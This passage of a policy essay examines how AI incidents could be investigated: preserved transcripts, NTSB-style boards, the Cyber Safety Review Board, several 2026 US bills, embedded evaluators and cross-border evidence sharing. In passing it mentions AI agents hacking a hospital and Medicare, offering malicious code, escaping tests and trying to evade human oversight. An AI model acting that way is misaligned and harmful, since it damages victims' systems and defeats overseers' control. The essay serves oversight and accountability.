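The archive would be unable to read what it held, so a developer might deposit the wrong week's records by mistake, or meaningless data on purpose. To guard against this, the archive could choose a few records at random on the day of the deposit and watch the developer open them.

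The main objection to this arrangement is the risk of leaks. An archive of every AI company's transcripts would be a tempting target, and a thief could trick or bribe the people who hold the keys. Depositing only the records around a suspected incident would be safer. Model weights are more dangerous to deposit than transcripts because a thief could run them. OpenAI's encrypted research model could stay on the company's premises while a third party held part of the key. The company then couldn't run the model without the third party, but it could still delete the file, so it would also need a duty to preserve it.

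### How crash investigators do it

Someone also needs the authority to open the archive. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for review boards based on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*.

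By law, the NTSB must investigate civil aviation accidents in the United States, and it can issue subpoenas. It cannot fine an airline or write safety rules, but it publishes its findings and recommends changes.

NTSB investigators rely on experts from the companies involved. The board makes the manufacturer, the airline and often the pilots' union "parties" to the investigation. These parties supply engineers who help gather and explain the evidence, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose findings, but only the board decides the probable cause. Under the same rules in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Hugging Face would both have been parties, and the board would have chosen which dates to investigate and written the report.

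The NTSB can punish a party that breaks its rules. In 2024, while the NTSB was investigating how a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, Boeing gave journalists information that the board had not released. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation but kept the company as a party.

The same investigation showed that subpoenas cannot produce evidence a company does not have. Boeing could find no record of who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory. It normally kept security camera footage for 30 days, and the work had taken place about four months before the accident, so it had already recorded over the footage when the accident happened.

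Critics worry that the companies will gain too much influence over the investigators. The NTSB needs help from the manufacturer's engineers to understand a new aircraft, but the manufacturer will often be the defendant in later lawsuits. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, warned about this conflict in a study of the NTSB around 2000. In aviation, the parties often have opposing interests, so an airline will usually point out the manufacturer's mistakes. Such a check is harder to arrange after an AI incident, because perhaps only the developer understands how it trained the model. Engineers from a rival could question the developer's account, but few developers would want a rival to read their transcripts.

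American law is also meant to encourage witnesses to be frank. Litigants cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use facts its investigators gathered. An engineer can therefore admit to dismissing a warning without worrying that the board's criticism will be read out in court. A victim can still sue and prove the same facts from logs and emails. The law also bars the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could treat customers' conversations the same way.

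### A board without subpoenas

In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under an executive order from President Biden. Its members were government officials and private security experts, and it had no power to compel evidence.

The board's best-known review covered a 2023 break-in in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. Microsoft, which cooperated with the review, had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. In November 2023 it told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct its website until the following March, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. So even a board without subpoena power could get a company to correct its public account. But neither the board nor Microsoft established how the hackers got the key, and Microsoft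 said it no longer had the logs that might have shown this.

Microsoft also had a strong reason to cooperate, because the US government is an important customer. A developer that had no government contracts and feared a lawsuit might have given the board little beyond a brief reply from its lawyers.

Congress never established the board in law. The department sent Congress *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), and a Senate committee examined the board's future in a hearing published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return. A statute requiring the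 board to exist would have made it harder for the department to end its work.

### Two proposals for a new board

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations on 24 September 2026. The board would not assign fault, and its structure closely follows the NTSB's. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists.

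Fixed terms may not protect the members from a president who wants to replace them. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

Markey's board would also study near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a voluntary system in which people could report them anonymously. Pilots have long had a similar system, but there are thousands of pilots and only a handful of leading AI developers, so a report about a very capable model escaping from a very large test might identify the company even with its name removed.

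Two House members, the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres, introduced a rival bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the cyber security agency CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing incidents and would need the votes of a majority of its members to open a case. Published criteria would make an embarrassing incident harder to ignore, but a majority could still decline to investigate it.

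Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill has rules on access to information, but neither account of the bill mentions subpoenas. Without subpoena power, the new board would have the same weakness as the old one. Because it would sit within CISA, it would also depend on the department that dismissed its predecessor.

The two accounts also describe its legal effect differently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, while ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on its findings. The second version would protect a developer much more, because under the first a hospital could still use the board's report to support its own lawsuit. Congress should make the wording clear on this point, since company lawyers will read it before they let an engineer speak to the board.

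### Reports that nobody could use against the developer

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would offer developers broader protection. The developer of one of the most capable models would have to send the Commerce Department a detailed description within seven days of learning that the model had done something dangerous. Reportable incidents include attempts to evade human oversight or get unauthorised access to systems, and credible attempts to steal weights. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs about an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

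Developers would also have to report cases where only luck prevented a serious incident. In AISI's July incident, a volunteer refused malicious code that an agent had offered. If a developer's agent tried the same thing with code that could have done serious damage, the developer would have to report it even though the volunteer refused the code.

Neither the hospital nor prosecutors could use such a report in court against the developer that submitted it. No level of government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. These rules would encourage developers to report early and frankly. They would also let a company tell Commerce about a serious failure knowing that the FTC could not use the report to bring a case.

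The restrictions have exceptions. Anyone could still use the same facts if they obtained them independently. Agencies could use the report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The government presented its June order against Fable 5 as a national security measure, so a determined administration could probably find a way to act on what it had read. Commerce could also share reports with intelligence agencies and the police, under the same restrictions.

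The bill would not require developers to keep transcripts or attach them to a report. Commerce could subpoena records to check whether a developer had complied, and violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A subpoena would help expose a misleading report only if the records still existed.

Moran thinks a separate reporting bill will pass more easily than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). LegiScan's legislative database entry, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists no progress beyond the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

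### Private verifiers

The broad bill that Moran wanted to avoid was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Under the draft, CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations". Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would each have to retain one. According to ArcaMax, the verifiers would check each developer's safety measures twice a year and send the results to CAISI.

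Verifiers would usually start work before an incident, so investigators could use their reports to learn what a developer had known about its weaknesses. If a verifier had warned in March that nobody was watching test agents' network traffic, the developer could hardly call an escape in July unforeseeable. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers would have to disclose hazards that verifiers found, and that some in the industry objected to the audits and the data sharing. Companies reasonably worry that a thief could use a verifier's files to find where a developer's defences were weak.

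Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the *FRONTIER Act*, which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Under this version, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to put problems in writing.

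The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses the fear that developers could capture their verifiers. Under the June draft, developers would choose and retain their verifiers, and a firm that wants next year's contract may soften its criticism. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. It would also have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the audit business remains independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

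The commentary adds that the new bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, which California's law does not require.

The bill's future is uncertain, partly because it would limit states' power to write their own rules. On 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would let states keep more protective laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet published the new text.

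### Evaluators who are already in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could be very useful on the first day of an incident. In July, an evaluator already on OpenAI's premises could have asked for a copy of the message board before anyone restarted a server.

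The clearest published result since then is METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted and did not cover an incident. There is less public evidence of what OpenAI has done to keep its promise.

Johnson points out that developers control the scope, terms and length of outsiders' access. Evaluators embedded at a developer may also come to share its staff's outlook. Changing the evaluators every year and paying them from a common fund would help. They would be more useful to a government if they had a legal right to report an incident without the developer's consent.

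| Body | Who opens a case | Who can compel evidence | Who publishes | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The board, by law for aviation accidents | The board | The board | Report barred from damages cases; facts allowed |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2022–2025) | Homeland Security or the president | Nobody | Homeland Security | No special protection |
| Markey's proposed board | The board | The board | The board | Assigns no fault or liability |
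| ROOT CAUSE Act's proposed board | A majority of the board | Unclear | Unclear | Assigns no liability |
| Commerce, under the AI Incident Reporting Act | The developer, by reporting | Commerce, to check compliance | Nobody; Commerce informs Congress | Barred against the developer that reported |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement | Nobody | The evaluators, within agreed terms | No special protection |

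Of the proposals, Markey's comes closest to providing what the Hugging Face investigation lacked, because its board could demand records and publish its own conclusions. But the board may never exist, because the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and several have promised to investigate AI companies. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Democrats want new rules in response to the agents' hacks, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws.

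Congressional committees could subpoena transcripts without waiting for a new board to be created. But they would be a poor substitute for one, because their members compete for attention and few have staff who could read a million messages between agents.

### Evidence that crosses borders

An American board could do little for Services Australia. If the AI Incident Reporting Act had been in force and had covered the model involved, OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce about the Medicare intrusion by 18 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Australia. But the bill's sharing clause covers only American agencies, so the bill would not have required Commerce to warn Australia.

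Under an international aviation convention, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives who see the evidence. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, the Ethiopian authorities sent the flight recorders to France for analysis rather than to the United States. The NTSB took part and later published its disagreements with Ethiopia's final report. If similar rules had covered the Medicare intrusion, Australia would have led the investigation, an American representative would have taken part, and OpenAI's engineers would have advised that representative.

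Rivals will share less than allies. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If the channel had existed when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, American officials could have asked whether a Chinese laboratory had lost control of its agents, and China could truthfully have said no. But a guilty government would probably have said the same, so the answer alone would have been weak evidence.

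The two governments could exchange something easier to check, such as which internet addresses appear in both their investigations. Each might want to find these matches without revealing the rest of its list. Exchanging ordinary hashes (digital fingerprints) of the addresses would not keep the lists secret, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and anyone could hash them all to identify the ones on a list.

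A method called private set intersection avoids this. Each side scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up with the same scrambled form, while the others stay unreadable. A dishonest government could still try to discover addresses on the other side's list by submitting millions of guesses, so both sides would need to limit the length of their lists. Companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face could use the same method to compare hostnames after a break-in.

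Agencies can also share a lead without revealing its source. An agency that has intercepted an attacker's messages might just tell the hospital's government to look for connections from a certain address between 23:10 and 23:20 on Saturday. If the hospital's logs show those connections, its government has evidence of its own, and the agency has not revealed whose messages it read. A lead can still reveal its source if few people could have known the information in it, so agencies will sometimes refuse to provide one.

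### Sharing the evidence from one attack

The table below is an illustration, not a summary of existing law. It assumes the hospital's country has an investigation board with powers like the NTSB's, and developers deposit fingerprints of their logs every hour.

| Who | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Its own disks and logs, copied before cleaning | A list of what the agent did on its systems | Facts it can use in a lawsuit |
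| Police | Confirmation that likely developers and the server rental firm have preserved Saturday's records | The suspect account's transcript and payment records, under a warrant | Evidence for a trial, with its chain of custody |
| Investigation board | Notice of the attack and the deposited fingerprints | Transcripts, staff interviews and supervised use of the model | The relevant training records |
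| Intelligence agency | The rented server's address and the times of the attack | Account details, if the evidence points to a foreign state | The board's technical findings |
| Government AI institute | A request to stand by for tests | The model version and enough of the transcript to set up reruns | The developer's repaired model, for testing |
| Developer | The commands to search for, without patients' data | A draft of the facts, to check for errors | The final report |
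| Public | What happened and which services stopped | A preliminary account of the facts | The final report, with any redactions marked |

On the first day, the police should collect the latest fingerprints before they send anyone the list of commands. The hospital does not know whose model attacked it, so the police have to approach several developers, and one of them may be at fault. If that developer then deleted an incriminating record, its chain would no longer match its deposit.

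A month is enough time to report the basic facts. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report in about that time, though its final reports often take more than a year. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in the draft, but the board should publish the developer's objections separately instead of negotiating over tone, as METR and OpenAI did. The hospital should learn which patients' files the agent copied without waiting for the final report, because those patients may need to protect themselves from fraud.

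The hardest choice is when to delete the innocent customers' conversations that developers preserved on the first day. Three months would give the police a reasonable time to find the right account. But if they later traced the attack to a developer that nobody had suspected, its transcripts from that Saturday would probably be gone, leaving only account details and fingerprints. Keeping every developer's records for a year would avoid that, but it would mean storing millions of people's private conversations to investigate one attack.
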